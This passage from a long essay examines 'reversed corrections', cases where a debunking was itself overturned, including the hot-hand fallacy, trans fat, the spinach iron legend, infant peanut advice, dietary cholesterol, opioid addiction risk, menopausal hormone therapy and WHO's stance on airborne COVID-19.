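The same correction changed the results of later studies that had seemed to confirm the 1985 finding. In a replication with Olympic players who took 40 shots each, the average difference went from −2 points to about +18. Miller and Sanjurjo calculated the corrected figure from the published averages because the researchers declined to share their data. For 33 players in the NBA's three-point contest, the corrected difference was 8 points.

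A blog post, *the original hot hand preprint* (2015), accuses the original researchers of trying, thirty years later, to minimise their error. Whether or not that is fair, we don't need their agreement to establish that the average in the table is 5/12.

### What remains disputed

The calculation shows that the 1985 method was biased, but not how large the hot hand is. Ritzwoller and Romano separate three questions that people often conflate: whether shooting is streaky, how strong and widespread the streakiness is, and whether people overestimate it.

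On the first question, Ritzwoller and Romano agree that some players are streaky some of the time. But they found that the evidence in the Cornell data comes almost entirely from one man, labeled Shooter 109. He began with nine misses in a row. Later he made 16 of 17 shots, missed 15 of the next 18, and then made 16 in a row. Miller and Sanjurjo had counted five players as individually streaky. With 26 players, however, about one should pass an ordinary significance test by luck. After adjusting for this, Ritzwoller and Romano consistently found only Shooter 109 to be streaky. Of the eight tests they ran on the whole group, four were significant at the 5% level with him included, and only one without him.

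The other players may still have had a hot hand, because the experiment was too small to detect a modest one. Ritzwoller and Romano consider a case in which half the players shoot 3.8 percentage points better after three hits and 3.8 points worse after three misses. They regard this as a generous estimate of realistic streakiness, based on how much NBA players differ from one another. Their formulas imply that an experiment would need about 17,000 shots to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, and the Cornell experiment had about 2,500.

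In that scenario the average difference across all players is also 3.8 points, less than a third of the corrected estimate of 13. The two figures are barely compatible, since a standard error of 4.7 gives a 95% range of roughly 4 to 22 points. Miller and Sanjurjo argue that 13 points is, if anything, too low, because three hits in a row are an imperfect sign that a player is hot, and some of the shots counted as "hot" come from players who were merely lucky. This is reasonable, but it depends on hot spells being real and lasting, which a few thousand shots can't establish for most players. The evidence that some streakiness exists seems to me much stronger than the evidence for any particular size.

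Data from real games are plentiful but harder to interpret, because a player who has made a few shots may attempt harder ones or attract closer defenders. Pelechrinis and Winston (2022), in *The hot hand in the wild*, used tracking data from two NBA seasons, with about 200,000 shots in each, to estimate the difficulty of every shot. After consecutive made shots, some players shot better than expected, but the average player shot slightly worse. Kemba Walker's shooting percentage was 2.5 points above expectation after one made shot and 12.7 points above it after four, though the latter figure is based on only 30 shots.

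Free throws avoid the problem of changing defenders. Yaari and Eisenmann (2011), in *The Hot (Invisible?) Hand*, examined every free throw from five NBA seasons and found evidence of streaks. They could not tell whether success itself made further success more likely or players had better and worse periods, though they suspected the latter. *Mapping Academic Sports Analytics* (2026) reports that a 2010 study by Jeremy Arkes of a full season of free throws found that making one raised the chance of making the next by 2 to 3 percentage points. Both studies predate the discovery of the bias, so they support streakiness independently of the reanalysis, but they suggest the effect may be small.

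Researchers have not settled whether people overestimate the hot hand. Miller and Sanjurjo say players and coaches may sometimes see a hot hand where there is none, or respond too strongly to a real one. Ritzwoller and Romano found that none of the available estimates of people's beliefs could be compared directly with measurements of actual streakiness.

The 1985 correction's claim that shooting is like tossing a coin has therefore been reversed, at least for some players. Its claim that fans suffer from an illusion is closer to withdrawn than reversed, because fans may still believe in a stronger hot hand than really exists. If a much larger experiment found that most players have no hot hand, part of the original conclusion would be restored, but the 1985 method would still be biased.

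I would call the 1985 correction a reasonable mistake. Its flaw could be found by arithmetic alone, and *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that it is related to a bias in economic data that Stephen Nickell had described in 1981, but specialists missed it for about thirty years. The confidence with which the correction was stated is harder to defend, because failing to find an effect in a small sample is weak evidence that the effect doesn't exist. Tversky himself had shown with Daniel Kahneman in 1971 that researchers tend to underestimate how large their samples need to be.

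### Four questions for each case

Few disputes in nutrition, medicine or politics turn on a calculation that fits in a small table. The same questions can still be put to each of them:

1. What exactly did the original claim say?
2. What did the correction say, and how confidently?
3. What replaced the correction: the opposite verdict, a statement that the matter is unsettled, different advice or a different definition?
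4. Does anything besides a newer authority support the replacement?

The first two questions matter because people often remember a broader claim than anyone made. For example, evidence that the hot hand exists may not show that fans judge it accurately.

Under the fourth question, new measurements, a calculation that others can repeat or a newly released document would count as support, but a second agency repeating the verdict would not. If only a newer verdict supports the replacement, the case shows that accepted opinion changed, but it gives little reason to think that someone tracking the truth would have rejected the original correction.

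## Reversed corrections in nutrition

Diet trials are slow and expensive, so health organisations often advise people about a food before anyone has tested the advice directly. Trans fat is the clearest reversed correction of the four cases here. A popular debunking about spinach relied on an error that nobody can find. Paediatricians withdrew their advice on peanuts years before they adopted the opposite advice, and US officials dropped the limit on dietary cholesterol without saying that cholesterol was harmless.

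### Trans fat

Food manufacturers make partially hydrogenated oil by treating liquid vegetable oil with hydrogen gas until it is solid or nearly solid. This changes some of the oil's unsaturated fat molecules from their naturally bent cis form to the straighter trans form. Science News' *50 years ago, margarine’s ‘healthy’ reputation began to melt away* (2024) reprints an April 1974 report of claims that margarine, often made with this oil, was worse for the heart than the foods it replaced. Doctors had been recommending margarine for heart health.

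The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a US consumer group, took the other side for several years, and in 1986 it called Burger King's switch to partially hydrogenated oil "a great boon to Americans' arteries". KASU's *The Forgotten Fascinating Saga of Crisco* (2012) summarises research by David Schleifer, who concluded that pressure from such activists was crucial in persuading fast-food chains to give up beef fat and palm oil.

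The group's newsletter published the correction, *The truth about trans* (Blume, 1988), which argued that trans fats posed no greater health risk than the natural cis forms. It cited animal studies and criticised the experiments that suggested harm. Critics usually quote the article as saying that the charges against trans fat "just don't stand up". The US National Agricultural Library's abstract doesn't include this quotation, but supports it as a summary of the article.

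Blume had official support. CSPI's own timeline, *Artificial Trans Fat*, acknowledges that preliminary studies in the 1970s and 1980s linked trans fat to heart disease. But reviews commissioned by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1976 and 1985 concluded that the evidence as a whole didn't show harm.

Two years after Blume's article, the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan tested almost exactly her comparison. They gave 59 healthy adults three diets for three weeks each. The diets differed in the source of 10% of the calories, which was a cis fat (oleic acid), trans fat or saturated fat. The table shows how levels of two kinds of blood cholesterol on the trans and saturated diets differed from those on the cis diet, in milligrams per decilitre.

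| Diet | LDL cholesterol | HDL cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| Trans fat | +14 | −7 |
| Saturated fat | +18 | no change |

High LDL raises the risk of heart disease, while people with high HDL tend to have a lower risk. Trans fat was therefore worse than cis fat on both measures. Adding the changes in LDL and HDL gives a rise of 7 for trans fat and 18 for saturated fat, so a researcher who measured only total cholesterol would have preferred trans fat. This may be why it had looked like an improvement on beef fat.

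In *Transforming Perceptions About Trans Fatty Acids* (Platzman 1998), the nutrition professor John Allred explains that researchers in the 1960s added trans fat to people's diets and saw no change in cholesterol, whereas later researchers replaced cis fat with trans fat and saw a rise. He concluded that removing cis fat is what causes the harm. His explanation may account for some of the rise in LDL, but not for the fall in HDL, because the saturated-fat diet in the Dutch trial removed just as much cis fat and HDL didn't fall.

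Cholesterol is only an indicator of risk, and the Dutch trial was far too short to count heart attacks. The Nurses' Health Study followed about 85,000 American women for eight years, which was long enough to count them. Its researchers reported in 1993 that women who ate the most trans fat had about 50% more coronary heart disease than those who ate the least (95% confidence interval 12% to 100%). These women had chosen their own diets, so other habits might explain part of the difference. The Dutch researchers had assigned the diets, which rules out that explanation for the change in cholesterol. The two studies have different weaknesses and both suggest that trans fat is harmful, so together they are much stronger evidence than either alone.

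CSPI changed its position quickly. In a 2004 petition, it said the newer studies had led it to first request trans fat labelling in October 1993. It filed a formal petition in 1994, according to its *Consumer Group Hails FDA’s Decision To Label Trans Fat*. Later, in *Health Advocates Tell Top Restaurants ‘Get an Oil Change’*, CSPI declared that "the debate is now over" and asked three dozen companies to stop using the oils it had once welcomed.

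The government took much longer. According to a mock obituary for artificial trans fat by Lurie, CSPI's president, the FDA required it on labels in 2003, declared in 2015 that it was no longer "generally recognised as safe", and told manufacturers to remove it from food by June 18, 2018.

The correction, that trans fat was no worse than cis fat, gave way to the opposite verdict, which new measurements supported. The reversal covers only heart disease, although Blume's article also discussed cancer. To reject the correction in 1988, a reader would have had to trust a few preliminary studies over two official reviews, so the mistake was understandable. By the end of 1993 the evidence was much better, yet the oils kept their official status as safe for another 22 years. During those years, someone following the published studies would have given a different answer from someone following the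 regulations.

### Spinach and the misplaced decimal point

Someone can be right about whether spinach is unusually rich in iron but wrong about how people came to believe that it is.

The best-known version of the story appeared in the *British Medical Journal*'s 1981 Christmas issue. The haematologist Terence Hamblin wrote that German chemists in the 1930s had reinvestigated the iron in spinach and found that earlier workers "had put the decimal point in the wrong place", which made the figure ten times too high. He added that spinach was no better than cabbage, Brussels sprouts or broccoli. Other authors later attributed the error to a specific person, usually the German chemist Emil von Wolff or the physiologist Gustav von Bunge.

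Mike Sutton, a criminologist, told the story in a lecture in December 2009 as an example of the harm done by bad data. He began looking for a reference the next day and searched for weeks. *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (Sutton, 2010) reports that every source he traced led back to Hamblin's article, which had 13 references but none for the claim about the decimal point. Sutton concluded that Hamblin had made the story up, although Hamblin told him by email that he was sure he hadn't but couldn't remember his source.

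Rekdal (2014), in *Academic urban legends*, used the affair to show how rumours enter the scholarly literature when authors cite carelessly. Larsson's 1995 article, "The dissemination of false data through inadequate citation", repeated the story as fact. A science writer for McGill University admits that he took the story from a respected author and saw no need to check it when Hamblin apparently confirmed it. But Hamblin had only repeated the story, without any measurement or document to support it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2014) calls the debunking "a new shared delusion".

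Sutton's correction also contained errors. He later found that the nutritionist Arnold Bender had told the story in the 1970s, so Hamblin hadn't invented it. In *Spinach in Blunderland*, Mielewczik and Moll (2016) searched German and French sources that Sutton had missed and found that the figures really had been wrong, in two ways.

The first error was in the early analyses. In 1892 Bunge measured the iron in dried spinach and wrote that an older figure in a compilation by Wolff, half a gram per 100 grams of dried leaves, was 16 times too high. He still found more iron in spinach than in most foods, and after he lectured on the subject in 1895, more than 200 newspapers reported this over the next 15 years.

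The second error was to mistake dried spinach for fresh. Fresh leaves are about 91% water, so 100 grams of dried spinach comes from about 1,100 grams of fresh. *Dietetic Notes* (1908) gives 40 mg of iron per 100 grams of dried spinach, and warns readers to allow for the water. Doing so gives

40 mg × 0.09 = 3.6 mg per 100 grams of fresh spinach.

A reader who ignores the warning overstates the iron by a factor of 11, which looks much like the effect of a misplaced decimal point. Mielewczik and Moll found a 1912 textbook that listed 0.0045% iron for fresh leaves and 0.045% for dried ones. They also found a 1960 German article that blamed a tenfold exaggeration in textbooks of the time on confusion between dry and fresh weights.

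Mielewczik and Moll declare Sutton's main conclusion "busted", which goes somewhat too far. They show that a roughly tenfold discrepancy existed and that people were discussing it before Hamblin or Bender, but not that anyone misplaced a decimal point in a figure for spinach. Their closest evidence is one of Wolff's tables, in which the minerals in spinach ash add up to 101.7%. Changing the figure for iron from 2.1 to 0.21 would bring the total to just under 100%, but they think this reading is unlikely to be correct.

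*The wrong old narrative*, a researcher's blog post, identifies another possible source, a decimal error in a 1939 *Science* paper about dried peas and beans. It suggests that Bender's memory combined this error with other oddities in the record.

Spinach's reputation for iron has some basis. Sutton cites US government figures of 6.43 mg of iron in a 180-gram serving of boiled spinach and 4.42 mg in a 170-gram hamburger patty. But people can't absorb most of the iron in spinach. In August 1935 a science newsletter reported a University of Wisconsin finding that only a quarter of it was usable, and that other vegetables were no better. Hamblin was therefore right to doubt that spinach could replace meat as a source of iron, but he gave the wrong reason.

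The story of the decimal error is best described as withdrawn, since nobody can prove that no such misprint ever existed. Old publications have overturned Sutton's charge that Hamblin invented the story. The case is unusual because it required no new experiment. In 1981 a careful reader could have suspended judgment after noticing that Hamblin gave no source for the error. The missing source wouldn't have justified calling the story false, because many true statements also lack references.

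### Peanuts in infancy

In August 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) advised parents of infants at high risk of allergy to delay several foods, including "peanuts, nuts, and fish until 3 years of age". High risk meant a strong family history of allergy. The advice was more a precaution than a correction of a specific claim, but the AAP was telling parents that an ordinary practice, giving a baby peanut butter, might be dangerous.

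The reasoning was sensible for its time. People become allergic to a food only after their immune system has been exposed to it, and an infant's gut and immune system are immature, so delaying exposure seemed prudent. Peanut allergy can kill, and no child needs peanuts, so waiting appeared to carry almost no risk. A Californian trial led by Robert Zeiger also provided some support. Mothers and high-risk infants avoided several foods, with peanuts delayed until age three, and the infants had fewer food allergies in their early years, but the advantage had disappeared by age seven. The committee had no trial that isolated the effect of delaying peanuts.

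In January 2008 the AAP withdrew the advice. Its new report said there was "no current convincing evidence" that delaying solid foods beyond four to six months protected children from allergic disease. The report explicitly included peanuts but did not tell parents to introduce them early. Someone who knew only the latest advice would have said that the timing probably didn't matter.

Later that year, Gideon Lack's group in London published evidence that avoiding peanuts in infancy might increase the risk of peanut allergy. They compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain, where babies rarely ate peanuts, with Jewish schoolchildren in Israel, where babies commonly ate a peanut snack. Peanut allergy affected 1.85% of the British children and 0.17% of the Israeli ones. Ancestry was unlikely to explain the difference, but the countries differ in many other ways.

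The same group then ran a randomised trial, Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP), and published it in 2015. They enrolled 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months who had severe eczema, an egg allergy or both. Before randomising them, the researchers pricked each infant's skin with peanut extract. They excluded those with a large reaction, who were probably allergic already, and analysed those with a small reaction separately. Half the families avoided peanuts until the child was five. The others gave the child at least 6 grams of peanut protein a week, in three or more meals. The researchers tested the children for peanut allergy at age five, in most cases by having them eat peanut under supervision.

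| Skin test at the start | Allergic at five after avoiding peanut | Allergic at five after eating peanut |
|---|---|---|
| No reaction | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Small reaction | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| Both groups together | 17.2% | 3.2% |

Across both groups, eating peanut prevented about one case of allergy for every seven children (1 / 0.14). The researchers also checked whether early eating only postponed the allergy. They had the children stop eating peanut for a year, and the difference remained. When they tested most of the same children again at around age 12, 15.4% of those from the avoidance group were allergic, compared with 4.4% of those from the peanut-eating group.

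LEAP can't show that early peanuts are safe for infants who already react strongly to them, because none took part. It also selected infants by eczema and egg allergy, while the AAP's 2000 advice applied to infants with a family history of allergy. The two groups overlap but aren't the same, though it is hard to see how delay could protect one when it did so much harm in the other. In 2017 an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health recommended giving peanut to the highest-risk infants from four to six months, after testing, and the AAP endorsed this.

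The AAP withdrew its advice seven years before the LEAP results, and experts later reversed the advice on the basis of that randomised trial. In 2000, though, a good judge of the evidence would have had little reason to predict the reversal. The available studies provided weak evidence that avoidance worked for a while, and none that it might cause allergy. A doctor who accepted the advice then and changed her mind only after the comparison with Israel was following the evidence about as well as anyone could.

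### Dietary cholesterol

The American Heart Association began recommending a limit of 300 mg of dietary cholesterol a day in the 1960s. A large egg contains about 190 mg, so two eggs exceed the limit. This implied that people were wrong to think they could eat eggs freely. The Dietary Guidelines for Americans, which the US government revises every five years, still included the limit in 2010.

The limit had experimental support from the start. In 1965 Ancel Keys and his colleagues fitted an equation to a series of feeding experiments. If a person goes from eating C₁ to C₂ mg of cholesterol per 1,000 calories and changes nothing else, the equation predicts that

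change in blood cholesterol = 1.5 × (√C₂ − √C₁) mg per decilitre.

Someone who eats 2,000 calories a day and cuts dietary cholesterol from 600 mg to 300 mg goes from 300 to 150 mg per 1,000 calories. The equation uses the square roots of those two figures, so the predicted change in blood cholesterol is 1.5 × (12.2 − 17.3), a fall of about 8. Cutting saturated fat from 15% to 10% of calories lowers it by 13.5. The effect of dietary cholesterol was therefore real but modest, and because of the square root, each further egg adds less than the one before. The equation has no natural threshold at 300 mg, which the committees that adopted it chose as a round number.

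In 2015 the scientists advising on the next edition declined to renew the limit. They wrote that the evidence showed "no appreciable relationship" between dietary and blood cholesterol, and that cholesterol "is not a nutrient of concern for overconsumption." Many journalists reported that eggs were safe after all.

The advisers had conceded less than that. They said that Americans did not overconsume cholesterol, which was a statement about intake, and average intake in the United States was already below 300 mg a day. They also said that dietary cholesterol had little effect on blood cholesterol, citing a 2013 guideline from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. But that guideline had said only that there was insufficient evidence to determine whether eating less cholesterol lowers LDL.

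The government then took a third position in its final guidelines, for 2015 to 2020. It dropped the 300 mg limit but said that this didn't make dietary cholesterol unimportant, and it told people to eat "as little dietary cholesterol as possible" within a healthy diet. Read literally, that advice is stricter than the old limit, but in practice it gave people no figure to stay under.

Later studies didn't settle the question. In 2019 researchers pooled six US cohorts with about 30,000 adults and found that each additional 300 mg of cholesterol a day was associated with a 17% higher risk of cardiovascular disease. They had measured diet only once, at the start of a median follow-up of 17.5 years. A 2020 study of three other US cohorts measured diet repeatedly and found no higher risk among people who ate up to one egg a day. In a 2019 advisory, the American Heart Association set no numerical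 target and recommended an overall eating pattern that happens to be low in cholesterol. The 2015 change was therefore both a change of advice and a partial withdrawal. Most specialists had come to think that saturated fat matters more, as Keys's equation already implied.

The 2025 to 2030 edition, which the government published in January 2026, widened the gap between official advice and expert opinion. It also has no numerical limit on cholesterol. It recommends protein at every meal, lists eggs and red meat among the sources, favours full-fat dairy products, and names butter and beef tallow, after olive oil, as options for cooking. It still limits saturated fat to 10% of calories, as before.

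In December 2024, the scientists on the official advisory committee had instead recommended more beans, peas and lentils and less red and processed meat. The American Heart Association welcomed the new edition's advice to eat less added sugar and highly processed food. But it warned that the advice on red meat could lead people to exceed the limit on saturated fat, and it continued to recommend low-fat dairy.

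The guidelines limit saturated fat to 10% of calories, or about 22 grams for someone who eats 2,000 calories a day. They also suggest three servings of dairy a day at that level. Three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams of saturated fat, and a tablespoon of butter adds 7. That leaves about one gram for all the day's eggs, meat and other food. A person can stay within the limit by choosing foods carefully, but not by following the most prominent recommendations freely.

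Regulators were slower than experts to act on trans fat, whereas the government's latest advice on whole milk moved away from the views of many experts. A language model's recommendation of whole milk in 2026 would match the government's advice and contradict the American Heart Association's. To grade that answer, a researcher would have to choose between the two or go back to the trials of saturated fat.

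## Reversed corrections in medicine

Drug trials avoid some of the difficulties of diet studies, because patients can take a drug or a placebo without knowing which. But doctors often have to advise patients before anyone has run a suitable trial, and they sometimes apply a trial's results to people very different from its participants.

### Opioids and the fear of addiction

For most of the twentieth century, American doctors were wary of prescribing opioid painkillers such as morphine and oxycodone for months or years because they thought patients would become addicted. In the 1990s pain specialists began telling them that this fear was largely a myth. In a 1996 joint statement, two American pain societies said that misunderstanding of addiction led doctors to withhold opioids unnecessarily, and that studies had found a low risk of new addiction in patients treated for pain. In 2000 the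 Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, published a guide that called some clinicians' concerns about addiction "inaccurate and exaggerated". Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, sponsored the guide.

The specialists were right that doctors were leaving many patients in needless pain, particularly those dying of cancer or recovering from surgery. But someone with a bad back may take opioids for decades, and hardly anyone had measured how often such patients became addicted.

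Much of the reassurance came from a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. They had searched the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one opioid. They found four well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 patients given an opioid. They concluded that addiction is "rare in medical patients with no history of addiction" (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review).

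The letter didn't explain how the researchers had looked for addiction. According to WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers*, the patients had received opioids during brief hospital stays. An encyclopedia entry on the letter, *Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics*, reports that Jick told the New York Times in 2003 that the study hadn't followed patients after they left. Its count of four addicted patients would therefore have missed anyone who became addicted after going home.

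In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues in Toronto searched for every article that had cited the letter and found 608. Two reviewers independently judged how each article used it. They found that 439 (72.2%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (80.8%) didn't mention that the patients were in hospital. At least 322 must have done both, since the two counts add up to 322 more than 608. Eleven other letters from the same months had a median of 11 citations. CBS News quotes one citing article that described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction".

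Leung and colleagues believe that these citations contributed to the opioid crisis in North America. Their count shows that authors misused the letter, but not how many prescriptions resulted. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*, citations more than doubled in 1996, the year OxyContin went on sale. Purdue was promoting the same message directly to doctors at the time, so it is hard to separate the letter's effect from the marketing's.

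Later research covered the patients the letter had left out. A 2015 review led by Kevin Vowles combined studies of people taking opioids for chronic pain and estimated that between 8% and 12% were addicted. An earlier Cochrane review had found signs of addiction in only 0.27%, but many of the studies it covered had excluded people with a history of addiction, and few were designed to look for it. The true rate depends on the patients and on the definition of addiction. Even so, few specialists would now tell a patient starting years of treatment not to worry about addiction, and in 2016 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to be much more cautious.

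For long-term treatment, doctors' original fear of opioid addiction was closer to the truth than the correction that replaced it. The correction still holds reasonably well for a few days of treatment in hospital. Some doctors took the new caution too far and cut off patients who had been taking opioids for years, which did serious harm. The CDC revised its guidance in 2022 partly for that reason.

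A careful reader in 1995 could have doubted the correction without foreseeing the overdose deaths. The letter was short and easy to find, and it plainly concerned hospital patients. Reading it would have shown that it gave no evidence that long-term treatment was safe, though not that such treatment was dangerous. Someone who counted articles would have found hundreds in agreement, many of which relied on the same four cases, and a language model trained on the medical literature of that time would have had the same problem.

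### Menopausal hormone therapy

Oestrogen relieves the hot flashes and night sweats of menopause. Taken alone, it can cause cancer of the lining of the uterus, so most women who still have a uterus take it with a progestin, a hormone that protects the lining. In the 1990s millions of American women took these hormones. Many expected them to prevent heart disease and dementia as well, according to Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs*.

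The expectation that hormone therapy would protect women against heart disease came largely from observational studies. In 1991 the Nurses' Health Study reported that women taking oestrogen had a 44% lower rate of serious coronary disease than women who had never taken it. But women who took hormones also tended to be wealthier and to see a doctor more regularly, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had measured. In 1998 a randomised trial of 2,763 women who already had heart disease found no overall benefit from hormone therapy.

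The Women's Health Initiative (WHI) then tested hormones in mostly healthy women. It randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to a placebo or a daily pill containing oestrogens from horses and a progestin called medroxyprogesterone. The researchers had planned to follow the women for about eight and a half years. They stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the number of breast cancers had exceeded a preset limit and the overall harms exceeded the benefits. The table gives cases per 10,000 women per year.

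| Outcome | Placebo | Hormones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 30 | 37 | +7 |
| Stroke | 21 | 29 | +8 |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 8 | 16 | +8 |
| Invasive breast cancer | 30 | 38 | +8 |
| Colorectal cancer | 16 | 10 | −6 |
| Hip fracture | 15 | 10 | −5 |

The increases total 31 and the decreases 11, a net rise of 20 cases per 10,000 women. That means roughly one more woman in every 500 would have one of these illnesses in a year of treatment. News reports often gave the 8 extra breast cancer cases per 10,000 as a relative increase of about 26%, which sounds much more alarming.

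A second WHI trial gave oestrogen alone to women who had had a hysterectomy. The Medical Letter's *Label Changes for Menopausal Hormone Therapy Products* (2026) summarises the results: these women had more strokes than the placebo group, but no more breast cancer or coronary heart disease. In 2003 the FDA nevertheless required a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on oestrogen products generally. The warning covered low-dose vaginal creams, which neither trial had tested and which release very little oestrogen into the blood.

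The trials were sound, but their average participant was about 63, more than ten years past the usual age of menopause. In 2007 the WHI researchers pooled both trials and grouped the women by years since menopause.

| Years since menopause | Relative risk of coronary heart disease | Extra cases per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 0.76 | −6 |
| 10 to 19 | 1.10 | +4 |
| 20 or more | 1.28 | +17 |

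The 95% confidence interval for women within ten years of menopause ran from 0.50 to 1.16, so the result is compatible with a halving of heart disease, no effect, or a small increase. The relative increase in strokes was about a third, with no clear difference by age, but strokes are uncommon in women in their fifties, so the number of extra strokes in that group is small. A further analysis in 2025, described in The Medical Letter, found that among women with moderate to severe hot flashes, hormones did not increase cardiovascular disease in those aged 50 to 59 but did so significantly in those aged 70 or over.

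These analyses suggest that the nurses and the trial participants may have differed in more than their general health. Most of the nurses had started hormones near menopause. If oestrogen affects healthy arteries differently from arteries that are already diseased, both sets of results could be partly right. But the trials had relatively few heart attacks among younger women, so the hypothesis remains unproven.

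In November 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, announced that the FDA would remove the warnings about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the box. Products that deliver oestrogen alone to the whole body would keep their boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining. The new labels recommend starting such treatment before age 60 or within ten years of menopause and no longer advise the lowest dose for the shortest time. Makary (2025), the FDA commissioner, and other officials wrote in *JAMA* that information about adverse events would stay in the package insert.

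JoAnn Manson, a Harvard professor and one of the WHI's investigators, thought the change could help. In OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025), she says the boxed warning "scares everyone away" and that doctors may now pay more attention to how the findings vary with age and health. The Democratic Women's Caucus (2026), a group in Congress that opposes the administration on most matters, also wrote to praise the decision.

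The critics objected mostly to the process and the breadth of the change. The FDA had held an expert panel in July 2025, but Public Citizen, a consumer group, points out that no panellist opposed removing the warnings. Public Citizen wanted a formal committee of independent advisers, though it was open to narrower updates to the labels. Former members of the WHI's safety board made a similar demand in *JAMA* in February 2026, according to the WHI's news page.

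Changing a label that treated a vaginal cream like a daily pill seems reasonable, but the evidence for the government's claims about benefits is much weaker. HHS stated that hormones may reduce cardiovascular disease "by as much as 50%" and Alzheimer's disease by 35% in women who start early. A Danish trial of 1,006 recently menopausal women found about half as many deaths and serious heart problems with hormones, but only 49 such events occurred in ten years, and the women knew whether they were taking hormones. The far larger WHI trials found no clear reduction. The Medical Letter advises against using hormones solely to prevent cardiovascular disease or dementia.

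HHS also described the 2002 increase in breast cancer as "statistically non-significant". That is defensible for the original report, in which the confidence interval just touched 1.00 and widened after an adjustment for the number of outcomes and interim checks, but it is misleading as a summary of current evidence. By 2020, after about two decades of follow-up, women assigned to the combined pill had 28% more breast cancer than the placebo group (confidence interval 13% to 45%). Women assigned to oestrogen alone had 22% less, so a label can't accurately describe the effect of "hormone therapy" on breast cancer without distinguishing between the two treatments.

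The FDA approved the first six revised labels in February 2026. In October the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists issued its first new guidance on menopause symptoms since 2014. HealthDay's *Is Hormone Therapy Right For Menopause Symptoms?* (2026) reports that the college now strongly recommends hormones as a first choice for hot flashes and has dropped its advice to use the lowest dose for the shortest time. The college still tells doctors to weigh each patient's risks of heart disease, breast cancer and blood clots.

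On October 30 the FDA approved new labels for three more patches, again without an advisory committee. According to EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026), officials told reporters they could provide the supporting evidence later, and warnings about cardiovascular disease and breast cancer remain elsewhere in the prescribing information. The Los Angeles Times' *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (2026) reports that demand for patches has risen so much that some women can't get them, although manufacturers have doubled production in a year.

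The reversal is partial. Experts have largely dropped the broad warning about hormones for women in their fifties who have troublesome symptoms, but they have not returned to the claim that hormones are a good way to prevent heart disease, which the WHI was designed to test. Someone who followed only the latest official announcement might well think they had.

### Airborne COVID-19

On March 28, 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) posted on social media: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." In an attached image, the agency called the opposite claim misinformation and said the droplets carrying the virus were too heavy to hang in the air. It told people to keep at least a metre apart, wash their hands and clean surfaces.

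Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "airborne". In hospitals, an airborne disease is one like measles, for which staff use special rooms and close-fitting respirators. The WHO reserved the term for infection by particles of up to 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), which it called aerosols, and assumed that larger droplets soon fell to the ground. On February 11 its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, had told reporters that the coronavirus was airborne, then withdrew the word later in the same press conference.

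But the claim that droplets fall quickly is about physics, and a reader can check it. In still air, a small drop of water soon reaches a steady speed at which the drag of the air balances its weight. Stokes's law gives that speed:

speed = (density of water × g × diameter²) / (18 × viscosity of air)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. Doubling the diameter makes the drop fall four times as fast. The table shows how long drops take to fall 1.5 metres, roughly the height of a standing adult's mouth.

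| Diameter (micrometres) | Speed | Time to fall 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 mm per second | 33 minutes |
| 10 | 3 mm per second | 8 minutes |
| 50 | 75 mm per second | 20 seconds |
| 100 | 300 mm per second | 5 seconds |

There is no physical threshold at 5 micrometres above which droplets stop floating. A 10-micrometre droplet can float for minutes, and often longer in a real room, because it shrinks as it dries and gentle air currents lift it. Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Australia, and other aerosol scientists had been making this point for years.

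The calculation shows that infectious particles could hang in the air, not that they infected many people. Some evidence for airborne spread was available before the post. On March 17 an American group reported that the virus remained infectious in laboratory aerosols for at least three hours, though a machine, not a patient, had produced them. Stronger evidence soon came from two outbreaks. At a two-and-a-half-hour choir rehearsal in Washington State on March 10, one singer with symptoms apparently infected 52 of the other 60 people present. In a restaurant in Guangzhou, members of two families caught the virus from a third family at a nearby table. Video recordings showed no close contact that explained the infections, and researchers measured very poor ventilation.

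The WHO's advisers also had reasons to doubt airborne spread. Early in the pandemic, each patient infected two or three others on average, compared with a dozen or more for measles, and people often lived with a patient without catching the disease. The advisers took this as a sign of spread at close range. The inference is weak, because aerosol is also most concentrated near the infected person, and a disease can spread through the air without being as contagious as measles. José-Luis Jiménez, a chemist at the University of Colorado, complains in Quartz's *A century ago, scientific theory labeled airborne transmission a form of superstition* that officials demanded proof for each case of aerosol infection, but that nobody had ever directly demonstrated infection by large droplets for any disease. Even if he overstates this, the agency does seem to have required much more evidence for airborne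 spread than for droplets.

Morawska's group e-mailed two senior WHO officials on April 1, four days after the post. According to Nature's *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne* (2022), the agency telephoned within an hour and held a video conference two days later. In a Quartz article that beSpacific excerpts, Jiménez says the officials were closed to the idea of airborne spread and that one yelled at Morawska. That is one side's account, but the agency didn't change its position after the meeting. In July, 239 scientists supported a public appeal to recognise airborne spread.

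The agency's wording then changed in stages:

| Date | WHO's position |
|---|---|
| March 28, 2020 | COVID-19 is not airborne |
| July 9, 2020 | Aerosol spread can't be ruled out in crowded, badly ventilated places |
| April 30, 2021 | People can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, mainly at short range |
| December 23, 2021 | The web page on transmission uses the word "airborne" |
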